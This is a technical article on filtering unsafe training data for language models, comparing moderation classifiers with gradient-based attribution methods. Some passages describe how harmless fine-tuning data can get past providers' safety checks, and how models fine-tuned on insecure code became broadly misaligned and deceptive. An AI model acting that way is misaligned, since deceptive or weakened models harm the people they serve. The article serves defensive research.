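# Filtering unsafe training data for language models: moderation classifiers and attribution-based selection compared

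## What makes training data unsafe, and how a filter is judged

A language model learns to produce text by training on a very large number of examples. Some examples make the model less safe. After training on them, it may explain how to commit a crime, give advice that injures people who follow it, or treat women and men differently for no good reason. Developers therefore filter the training data to remove these examples. They identify them by judging the content of each example or by estimating how each one changes the model. How well either approach works depends on the stage of training, the kind of damage and what the developer measures afterwards.

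### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in web pages, scientific papers, code and other documents. The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on prompts paired with the answers they want. Preference training uses a prompt with two responses and shifts the model towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating good answers. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly published training recipe, gives the reward only when a check confirms that the answer is correct.

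Some training stages use far more data than others. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has released in full. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a shorter "midtraining" stage on selected material used another 100 billion. The smaller of the two reasoning models was then trained on about 2.27 million fine-tuning examples and 200,000 preference pairs. A filter that needs one second of computing per example would process the fine-tuning set in 26 days on a single processor. If a pretraining document averages 1,000 tokens, the same filter would need about 187 years for the pretraining data.

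Some fine-tuning data is included to make the model safer. Ettinger and colleagues took about 90,000 of their fine-tuning prompts from three safety datasets. Data of this sort includes safety demonstrations, which pair a harmful request with a refusal or another safe answer. Developers want to keep these demonstrations even though they contain alarming words.

### Five kinds of unsafe example

Openly harmful answers are the easiest to recognise. For example, a user in a fine-tuning example might ask how to get into a neighbour's flat while she is away, and the answer explains how to force the lock. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that even a few such examples can damage a model. The difficulty is telling them apart from safety demonstrations, because the same question followed by a refusal shares half its text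 with the harmful version. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, includes such refusals by design in the safe part of its test data.

Biased labels are harder to see one at a time because the bias is a pattern across many entries. For example, a dataset that trains a model to name a person's occupation from a short biography might include "Maria heads the cardiac unit of a city hospital and operates twice a day", labeled "nurse". Nothing in the wording is objectionable, and the single wrong label could be a clerical slip. But if thousands of women who operate on patients are labeled "nurse" while men with the same biographies are labeled "surgeon", the model learns to use sex as a clue to occupation.

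Training data can also be unsafe when neither the text nor the label is wrong. Fine-tuning on harmless examples, such as a request for three ways to keep a desk tidy answered with a sensible numbered list, can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that this gives attackers a way around providers who let customers fine-tune a commercial model and check the uploaded data for explicit harm. An attacker could upload innocuous data and still get a less guarded model.

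Training a model on bad advice about one subject can make it behave harmfully on others. A model trained on thousands of bad answers about car repair, such as advice to spray cooking oil on squealing brake discs, may start giving harmful responses to questions that have nothing to do with cars. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect emergent misalignment. In its best-known case, models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively in ordinary conversation. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a control from that work in which the prompts presented the insecure code as teaching material, and the wider misbehaviour did not appear. So the harm depended on what the answer implied about the assistant giving it, as well as on the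 code itself. One explanation in the literature is that the model already contains something like a malicious character, learned in pretraining, and that the bad answers strengthen it.

The last kind occurs only in preference training. Suppose the prompt asks for a forty-word message falsely accusing a rival café of poisoning its customers. One response supplies the message, the other declines, and the first is labeled as preferred. Training on this pair rewards compliance, while training with the labels swapped would discourage it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* documents such pairs in the preference data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, where nobody had planted them. A filter for preference data must therefore consider which response contains the harmful text. Ettinger and colleagues left their rejected responses unfiltered because a poor response may provide a useful contrast.

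### Two questions about each example

A developer can filter training examples by what they say. One tool for this is a moderation classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to fall into a category of harm from a written list, called its harm taxonomy. Another is an LLM judge, a general language model that grades examples according to a written rubric.

The other question is what training on the example does to the model. Data attribution methods estimate this. As Jiao and colleagues define it, an attribution method takes three inputs: the training examples, the model's current parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a reference set, here a small collection of unsafe examples or outputs. It gives each training example a score that estimates how much the example contributes to behaviour like that in the reference set. Many methods use the gradient, the direction and size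 of the change that training on an example would make to the parameters. Attribution-based selection then removes the highest-scoring examples from the training data.

A moderation score depends only on the text and the taxonomy, so a developer can compute it once and reuse it for any model, whereas an attribution score is specific to one model and one reference set. Pan and colleagues object that classifiers are tied to predefined taxonomies and use no information about the training process. Attribution is similarly limited by its reference set and may miss harms that the set doesn't represent.

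The two questions should lead to much the same verdict on the burglary answer. They lead to different verdicts on the list of desk tips, whose text gives no reason for suspicion. The brake advice is an intermediate case, because a competent reader can see that it is dangerous but cannot tell from the text how far its effect will spread.

### Measuring detection

Researchers test how well a filter detects unsafe data by running it on a dataset in which they already know which examples are unsafe, often because they planted them. They then measure precision, the share of flagged examples that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe examples that the filter flags.

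Precision depends heavily on how rare unsafe examples are. If 2,000 of a dataset's 1,000,000 examples are unsafe, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 1,800 unsafe examples and 9,980 safe ones, so its precision is about 15%.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

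Recall is 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%. Precision is 1,800 / 11,780, or about 15%, so roughly 85 of every 100 removed examples were safe. The same classifier on a dataset with 100,000 unsafe examples would flag 90,000 of them and 9,000 safe ones, a precision of 91%. Nothing about the classifier has changed. In general, if p is the share of unsafe examples, r the recall and f the share of safe examples wrongly flagged, then

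precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

To reach even 50% precision in the original dataset at the same recall, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 1% of safe examples to about 0.18%.

Accuracy, the share of all examples that a filter sorts correctly, does not reveal this problem. The filter here is 99.0% accurate, but one that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates the same point with two sets of twenty items. Accuracy and recall are 0.6 in both sets, but precision falls from 0.6 to 0.33 when the number of positives drops from ten to five.

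Most filters give each example a score, and the developer removes examples that score above a chosen cutoff. Raising the cutoff usually increases precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), plotted across all possible cutoffs, summarises how well the filter ranks unsafe examples above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. A common way to compute AUPRC is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each unsafe example. If the only two unsafe examples rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75.

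A random ranking has an expected AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe examples, as Saito and Rehmsmeier explain. In the dataset above, that share is 0.002. An AUPRC of 0.4 would be far better than chance there but worse than chance in a dataset where half the examples are unsafe, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the share of unsafe examples.

Some studies instead report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 however rare the unsafe examples are, which makes the measure convenient, but it can make a classifier look better than it is. If the classifier in the table gives only a yes or a no, its ROC-AUC is 0.945, although most of what it flags is safe.

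### Measuring the retrained model

Filtering is meant to produce a safer model, so judging a filter requires testing a model. In a retraining test, researchers remove the flagged examples, train again from the same starting point and measure how the new model behaves. They compare it with a model trained on the full data, and preferably also with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random, because a smaller dataset may change behaviour by itself.

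The usual measure of behaviour is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers unsafely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate depends on the choice of requests, any disguise or added wording meant to get round a refusal, the settings for generating text, and the human or automatic judge who decides what counts as success. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each request succeeds 5% of the time, a study that tries each one once will record a rate near 5%, while a study that tries each one fifty times and counts any success will record about 92%. Rates from different studies are therefore often not comparable. Within one study, the requests, judge and settings must be the same before and after filtering.

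A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so careful studies also test general ability and needless refusal. Attack success rate is the wrong measure for biased labels. A suitable one is the difference between how often the model names the right occupation for women and for men.

Chance also makes filters harder to judge. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned small models five times on identical data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% of unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. A filter that appears to lower the compliance rate by five percentage points in a single run may therefore have had no effect.

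Retraining is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put one complete run of their larger model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million, with some 47 of those days going to pretraining and the stages just after it. Measuring the effect of every example separately would require retraining once per example, so researchers instead remove examples in groups, work with small models, or rely on detection scores, which need no retraining.

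But a detection score cannot replace the retraining test. The classifier in the table misses 200 unsafe examples, and we cannot tell from its 90% recall whether those 200 are enough to do the damage. Precision is the same whether the filter wrongly removes 9,980 recipes or 9,980 safety demonstrations, though losing the demonstrations could leave the model less safe than before. Some unsafe examples may also do more harm than others, in which case a filter that finds only the more harmful half could do more good than one with higher recall. The behaviour may also originate outside the data being inspected. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, suggest that a model may acquire some habits before fine-tuning begins, and that almost any fine-tuning then brings them out.

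Precision cannot distinguish between filters when every example in a dataset is bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, use datasets that consist entirely of wrong or unsafe advice on cars, careers or education, so any filter, even a random one, has a precision of 100%. The only way to compare filters is to remove the examples each one selects and train again, which they do twelve times per filter, varying the starting values and the order of the data.

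## Scoring examples with a moderation classifier

Most moderation classifiers began as safety checks for chatbots. Researchers also call them guard models because companies place them between the user and the assistant to flag dangerous requests and answers. To filter training data, developers run the same models over stored examples. A delay of a second does no harm here because no user is waiting, but the classifier needs a very low rate of false alarms because it has to process millions of examples, nearly all of them safe.

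### Building the classifier

Scoring starts with a harm taxonomy. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces Meta's taxonomy for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which has thirteen categories based on a hazard list from the industry consortium MLCommons. The categories include violent crimes, non-violent crimes, privacy, hate, and suicide and self-harm, each with a short definition. The answer explaining how to force a neighbour's lock belongs under non-violent crimes, which cover offences against property. The advice to spray oil on brake discs could fall under "specialized advice", which covers guidance on unsafe activities. The surgeon labeled "nurse" and the list of desk tips fit none of the categories.

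Some taxonomies are much finer. *SingGuard* (2026) divides 8 broad areas of harm into 27 categories and more than 80 types of risk. Fine categories matter most when a language model writes the classifier's training examples. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a coarse instruction produces a few stock cases, while narrow subcategories make the generator cover more forms of each harm. Narrow categories also let developers write harmless near misses, which share a harmful request's topic and vocabulary but not its intent. A near miss for the burglary request might come from a tenant who has lost the key to her own flat. Training on near misses reduces false alarms close to the boundary of a category, and *HaloGuard 1.0* adds everyday requests to reduce them elsewhere.

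The next task is to collect labeled texts. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe in full how they did this for Mistral AI's classifier of that name. They assembled about 54 million samples, 45.2 million of them from public text datasets with incompatible labels. One dataset might mark a text only as safe or unsafe, while another assigns it to one of many categories. The team turned every label into the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it promotes violence. A violent text gets a "yes" to that question and a "no" to a question about fraud, so the classifier has to learn the categories as well as the general difference between safe and unsafe. The team dropped samples where a separate language model disagreed with the dataset's label. They also had a language model produce another 4.4 million samples by rewriting safe texts so that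 each one violated a chosen category but not a closely related one.

According to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, adding 69,000 synthetic examples to an earlier model's training data raised its AUPRC on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. OpenAI made the examples from sentence templates that were hateful when filled in with a demographic group and safe when filled in with an object, such as a black blanket.

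The developers then fine-tune a pretrained language model in the ordinary way. They give it the text and the question and adjust its parameters until the next token it produces is the correct verdict.

### Running it over the training data

The developer gives the classifier each prompt together with its response, because the prompt alone doesn't distinguish a safety demonstration from a harmful example. In one of Shieldstral's training samples, a user asks how to make a weapon at home, the assistant declines, and the correct answer to whether the response promotes violence is "no". WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI built on a Mistral model, separately classifies whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal, as *TRACE* (2026) explains. A filter for fine-tuning data should use the classification of the response, not the prompt.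 For preference data, the developer can score each response separately with its prompt and look for pairs in which the preferred response is the more harmful one.

Some examples may be too long for the classifier to score at once. *RePolicy* (2026) lists a limit of 8,192 tokens for Llama Guard 4, so a developer would have to split a longer document, score each part, and keep the highest score.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *UniGuard* that a guard trained on single prompts and responses often fails when the same case appears as a log of an AI agent's actions or comes with a policy to apply. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats and trained the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the results. Its F1 score rose by an average of 45 points on three test sets with unfamiliar formats or policies. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both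 are high.

To rank examples, the developer needs a number as well as a verdict. A language model assigns each possible next token a raw value called a logit. Shieldstral's score s compares the logits of "yes" and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

If the logit is 1.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no", the score is 0.88. Pan and colleagues scored examples similarly with Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using the probability of the token "unsafe". OpenAI's API returns a score for every category, and they used the highest one.

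Some moderation classifiers return only a label. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, so the developer must decide how to treat the controversial examples. *RePolicy* counts them as unsafe, while Calvi and colleagues average the results of counting them as safe and counting them as unsafe.

A common cutoff is 0.5, but developers have little reason to trust it on a new dataset. Pham and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a guard's confidence matches its accuracy. They grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Every public guard they tested was off by more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. A guard with this fault might be 95% confident and right 60% of the time. It may still rank examples well, because scores that are all too high can keep their order. A developer can therefore choose the cutoff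 by labeling some examples from the actual training data.

People should then check a sample of the results. When Pan and colleagues needed some confirmed unsafe examples, they ran Llama Guard 3 over a training set of more than 40,000 examples and checked the candidates, of which there were fewer than 200, by hand. Checking the unflagged examples is harder because so few of them are unsafe. In the million-example dataset described earlier, 200 of the 988,220 unflagged examples were unsafe, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 0.2 unsafe examples on average. Reviewers will usually find more by checking examples that score just below the cutoff.

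### The main tools

The table shows the main classifiers in their current versions. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Classifier | Base model and size | Input | Output | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | GPT-4o | text, images | score per category | 13 fixed categories |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama, 12B | text, images | label and category | fixed |
| WildGuard | Mistral, 7B | text | three labels | fixed |
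| ShieldGemma | Gemma, 9B | text | score | adjustable |
| PolyGuard | Qwen2.5, 7B | text in 17 languages | labels and categories | fixed |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | text | risk level and category | fixed |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss, 20B or 120B | text | reasoning and label | written at run time |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4B | text, images | label, optional reasoning | written at run time |
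| Shieldstral | Ministral, 3B | text, images | score | written at run time |

OpenAI's moderation model is the only one of these classifiers that developers cannot download. It was introduced in September 2024, and OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says it is more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide still recommends the model and describes the service as free. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* page lists its categories as hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity, with subdivisions such as threats and instructions for self-harm.

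The open models differ most in their training data. PolyGuard's developers trained it on 1.91 million prompt-response pairs in 17 languages. Qwen (2025) designed Qwen3Guard for prompts and responses in English, Chinese and other languages. The difference matters when the data to be filtered is multilingual. Calvi and colleagues tested classifiers on responses in two multilingual test sets. WildGuard's F1 was 86.0% in English and 60.6% in Arabic, while PolyGuard's was about 88% in both languages.

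Newer models do not always score higher. On the English responses in that comparison, Llama Guard 4 scored 65.8%, well below WildGuard, which is a year older. ShieldGemma scored 58.3%, although the cutoff of 0.5 may partly explain its low score. The other open models in the table scored between 87% and 90%.

### Harms outside the taxonomy

Pan and colleagues' objection to predefined taxonomies largely holds for the fixed-category models. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on DynaBench, which pairs conversations with user-written rules. A business might, for example, forbid its assistant to promise refunds. Even when given these rules, the 8B version of Qwen3Guard still applied its own categories and flagged only 6 of the 267 violations.

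Promising a refund is not a harm in the usual sense, so this is a hard test. Calvi and colleagues ran an easier one on 52 categories of harm that they had drawn up independently of their training taxonomy. An early version of Shieldstral, trained only on public safety datasets, found 46% of the violations at a precision of 91%, so training on established categories had carried over to some new ones. Adding the rewritten texts to its training raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 76%.

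Shieldstral can use new categories because it takes the policy as part of its input. According to Mistral AI's announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral*, an operator writes the policy as a plain-language question and can change it without retraining the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also takes a written policy from the developer and reasons about it before giving a label. On the final version of the 52-category test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The fixed-category models performed unevenly across categories. For example, Llama Guard 4 scored 97.8% on the promotion of suicide but zero on kidnapping and on health risks.

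The test differs from data filtering in two ways. If the question is about assault, flagging a text about kidnapping counts as a false alarm, although a filter should remove both kinds of text. On the other hand, language models wrote the test examples, and another model discarded those whose labels it could not confirm, so the test probably has fewer ambiguous cases than real data.

Scores are lower on rules that do not concern familiar harms. Feng and colleagues used two test sets, DynaBench and their own AdaptiveSafety, which pairs records of AI agents at work with policies of 1 to 100 rules. About half the examples in each test set are violations, so a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 66%, the baseline in the last row of the table.

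| Model | DynaBench F1 (%) | AdaptiveSafety F1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (fixed categories) | 4.4 | 38.9 |
| DynaGuard 8B (policy-following) | 77.3 | 67.0 |
| AdaGuard 8B (policy-following) | 76.1 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (LLM judge) | 80.7 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (LLM judge) | 81.3 | 79.7 |
| Flag everything | 65.9 | 66.7 |

DynaGuard and AdaGuard each do better on the dataset built by their own developers. On AdaptiveSafety, DynaGuard's F1 is no higher than it would be if it flagged everything. GPT-5.2, a general model used as an LLM judge, scores about 80% on both datasets. AdaGuard's 88.7% is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on someone else's policy, where 67% to 81% is more realistic.

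Even 81% would be too low for many filtering tasks. On DynaBench, GPT-5.2 caught 75% of violations and wrongly flagged about 9% of compliant examples. If only 0.2% of a training set broke the policy, the same rates would mean that 1.6% of the flagged examples were violations.

A guard could do well on tests like DynaBench by ignoring the policy and flagging anything that looks suspicious. *LPG* (2026) checked for this by deleting the rules. The F1 of three policy-following setups fell from 27%, 55% and 57% to below 6%, so their verdicts depended on the rules. Rule order, which should not matter, also affected verdicts. When the researchers shuffled the rules, one small LLM judge kept the same verdict only about 80% of the time. Having it reason first raised that to 89%.

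A classifier trained to follow moderation policies has a modest advantage over a general model given the same policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger safeguard model scored an F1 of 82.9% on a public moderation dataset, against 80.4% for the general model that OpenAI built it from. Mozilla.ai's *gpt oss safeguard* page reports a similar 82.5% from a separate run. The gap was wider when OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right, with the safeguard model scoring 46.3% and the general model 32.5%. These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

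A written policy does not fully replace labeled data. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Training on one kind of task also does not fully prepare a classifier for another. In *DynaGuard* (2025), training a 4B model on safety data alone raised its F1 from 41.0% to 79.6% on standard safety benchmarks, but only from 26.7% to 33.3% on DynaBench. Training on DynaBench alone did not give the best results on standard safety detection, so the developers mixed the two datasets.

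A developer who discovers a new kind of harm can start by describing it in a paragraph instead of having to train a new classifier. But someone must first notice the harm and be able to describe it in terms of what a text contains.

### What a score costs

Pan and colleagues also object that moderation classifiers require a lot of time and computing for data collection and training. Only whoever builds the classifier has to do that work. Mistral AI has already trained one on 54 million samples, and anyone can download it for free. Pan and colleagues used ready-made classifiers too, both as baselines and to find examples for their own method. The objection does apply when a developer needs a category that no existing model handles well and must collect tens of thousands of labels for it.

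Filtering a dataset with a classifier requires running inference on every example. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about 6 to train on it. Scoring a dataset with a classifier of C parameters therefore takes about C / (3M) of the computing needed to train a model of M parameters on the same data once. That is about 3% for a 3B classifier and a 30B model, and a third if both models have 8B parameters. Shieldstral needs only one output token per question, but asking ten separate questions about each example takes roughly ten times as much computing.

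LLM judges and reasoning guards cost more. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) compared how well general models judge whether records of an agent's actions comply with a policy. Models of about 70B parameters were more than 88% accurate and took 200 to 360 milliseconds per example, while models of 3B to 8B were faster but only 61% to 69% accurate. A specially trained 4B model came close to the large ones. At 360 milliseconds per example, a 70B judge would take about nine and a half days to score the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples of Olmo 3. On four processors at $2 an hour each, this would cost about $1,800, or less than a tenth of a cent per example. At the same rate, scoring 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens would cost about $4.7 million, more than the $2.75 million for a complete training run of the larger Olmo 3 model.

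Reasoning guards write many tokens before each verdict, which slows them down even when they are small enough to run on cheap hardware. The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, as TechInformed reports from its model card, and so does Shieldstral. But OpenAI considers gpt-oss-safeguard too demanding to run on all of a platform's content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company first runs small, fast classifiers with high recall and passes only what they flag to a reasoning model. If the small classifier flagged 2% of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning examples, the reasoning model would have 45,400 to process. Any unsafe examples that the small classifier missed would never reach the reasoning model.

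### What the text does not reveal

A moderation score doesn't depend on what the model has already learned. Suppose one model already explains how to force a lock whenever a user asks, and another refuses. Training on an example that gives this explanation would change the first model very little, because the answer is already likely and the gradient is small, but it could change the second a good deal. The classifier gives the example the same score for both models. It also gives the hundredth near-copy of the example the same score as the first, although the model learns less from each successive copy.

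This matters less when the most harmful texts also have the most harmful effects. Jiao and colleagues found that LLM-based classifiers can match or beat attribution in some applications, so an example's content is sometimes enough to decide whether to filter it out.

The classifier also scores each example separately, but the model learns from all of them together, so the classifier misses patterns across examples, such as the biased occupation labels. Fifty harmful answers may do less damage in a dataset with 5,000 refusals than in one without refusals. Private information can also be split across documents. One document might name the only night porter at a small hotel, and another might give the porter's home address without the name. Neither document necessarily violates privacy on its own, but a model trained on both could reveal where the named porter lives and when the house is likely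 to be empty.

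## Scoring examples by their effect on the model

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, which researchers call leave-one-out retraining. If the retrained model is less likely to produce the unsafe outputs in the reference set, the example contributed to them.

One training run per example would take too much compute for a large dataset. The developer would also have to repeat each run many times and average the results, because removing one example usually changes a model less than changing the random seed does. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoRIF* for 50 examples, with 50 seeds, but their model was small and their dataset had only 1,024 examples. According to Jiao and colleagues, even approximate versions of the test need hundreds of retrained models. Attribution methods instead estimate the result from a model that the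 developer has already trained.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017) showed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* how to make this estimate for a neural network using the influence function, an older tool from statistics. The method calculates where the parameters would settle if an example's weight changed by a tiny amount, rather than removing the example outright.

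Let θ stand for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, which is low when the model finds the example's answer likely. Training on n examples looks for the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters move by some amount Δ, to the point that minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

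∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. The slope of R was zero at θ̂. A short distance away it is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, which records how quickly the slope changes as each parameter moves. Write g(z) for ∇L(z, θ̂), the gradient of z at the trained parameters. If ε is small enough to ignore its product with Δ, the equation becomes

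HΔ + εg(z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g(z).

This move changes the loss on an unsafe reference example r by about g(r)ᵀΔ, the dot product of r's gradient with the move. Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, and therefore

change in loss on r ≈ (1/n) g(r)ᵀH⁻¹g(z).

A large positive value means that the unsafe answer would become less likely without z. Since 1/n is the same for every example, a filter can rank the data by g(r)ᵀH⁻¹g(z) and remove the top of the list. For a whole reference set, it can use the average gradient. (Training actually moves the parameters along −g, but the two minus signs cancel.)

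Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as a measure of how strongly the other training examples resist the removal of z. If thousands of refusals constrain certain parameters, one burglary answer that acts on those parameters will hardly change them, so H⁻¹ lowers the answer's score.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Large networks rarely satisfy either condition, so researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of H, which is called damping. Koh and Liang tested the result on a network that had not converged. The predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes after retraining, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

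A model with 7 billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 49 billion billion entries, too many for any computer to store or invert. EK-FAC, a standard approximation, handles each layer separately and builds the layer's part of H from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 281 trillion entries with about 34 million. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the curvature in each main direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence estimates to models of up to 52 billion parameters, and its results were competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation.

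DataInf uses a cruder approximation. It treats H as an average of one simple matrix per training example, and averages the inverses of these matrices instead of inverting their average, which gives a formula that can be computed directly. DataInf was tested mainly on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by freezing the model and training small matrices added to its layers.

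### Leaving out the curvature

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which avoids the curvature matrix by instead estimating how much the loss on r fell each time the model trained on z.

In one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, training on z changes the parameters by −ηg(z). The loss on r therefore falls by about η g(r)·g(z). The ideal score adds this up over every step that used z. Nobody stores the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses the checkpoints that developers save during training:

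TracIn(z, r) = Σ ηᵢ gᵢ(r)·gᵢ(z),

where gᵢ is the gradient at checkpoint i and ηᵢ the learning rate around that time.

Leave-one-out testing and TracIn treat duplicated examples differently. Suppose a dataset has a hundred copies of the answer explaining how to force a neighbour's lock. Removing any one copy would change almost nothing, so even a perfect leave-one-out test would give all hundred a low score, and a filter would keep them. TracIn credits each copy with its share of the fall in loss. Garima and colleagues make this argument against influence functions, and add that modern networks are rarely trained close enough to a minimum for the derivation of influence functions to apply.

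*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal version of TracIn unrealistically assumes the model trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent. For a batch of b examples, Garima and colleagues give each one 1/b of the estimated effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may also make the estimates less accurate. In Garima and colleagues' image classifier, scoring with an early checkpoint found more mislabeled deer and frogs, while scoring with a later one found more mislabeled trucks. Gradients also shrink as the loss levels off. In a smaller digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did. A developer who scores data with only the finished model may therefore be using the least informative checkpoint.

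### Direction, length and curvature

The choice of formula can change which example a filter removes. For example, a model with only two parameters might have a gradient of (3, 4) on the reference set, (6, 8) on training example A and (30, −10) on training example B.

The dot product is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 for A and 3×30 − 4×10 = 50 for B. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions count. The lengths are 5 for the reference, 10 for A and about 31.6 for B, which gives cosines of 1.0 for A and 0.32 for B. For the influence function, suppose H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means that the same small change raises the loss on the rest of the data four times as much when made to the second parameter as when made to the first. Using the inverse of H divides the second term of each dot product by four, so the scores become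 18 + 8 = 26 for A and 90 − 10 = 80 for B.

| Score | A | B | Removed first |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Dot product | 50 | 50 | tie |
| Cosine similarity | 1.0 | 0.32 | A |
| Dot product with curvature | 26 | 80 | B |

Example A points in exactly the same direction as the unsafe reference. Example B pushes the first parameter hard in the unsafe direction and the second in the safe direction, but the second parameter barely moves, so B loses most of its safety benefit.

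Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) chose cosine similarity for *LESS*, a method of selecting fine-tuning data for a particular skill, because dot products are affected by the length of an answer. An answer's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and shorter answers tend to have larger gradients. When Xia and colleagues ranked examples by dot product, they mostly selected short answers, and the resulting models were markedly worse. This matters for safety data because many refusals are a single sentence. Ranking by dot product could put them near the top or bottom mainly because they are short.

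Cosine similarity also discards the size of each gradient, so an example that repeats what the model already does can get the same score as one that teaches it something new. A filter that uses cosine similarity therefore loses part of attribution's advantage over a moderation classifier.

### Gradients as the optimiser uses them

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and another of their squares, v, and moves the parameter in proportion to m/√v. A gradient of a given size therefore moves a parameter less if that parameter's gradients are usually large.

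Adam's rescaling can change the sign of a score. Suppose gradients for the first parameter are typically about ten times as large as those for the second. If we ignore the averaging over earlier steps, Adam would turn B's gradient of (30, −10) into something like (3, −10). The dot product with the reference gradient then falls from 50 to 9 − 40 = −31, so B makes the unsafe outputs less likely under Adam, although it makes them more likely under plain gradient descent.

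LESS therefore compares the reference gradient with the update that Adam would make, Γᵢ(z):

LESS(z, r) = Σ ηᵢ cos(gᵢ(r), Γᵢ(z)).

The values of m and v depend on the data the model has already been trained on. To get them, Xia and colleagues first train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four passes and save a checkpoint after each pass.

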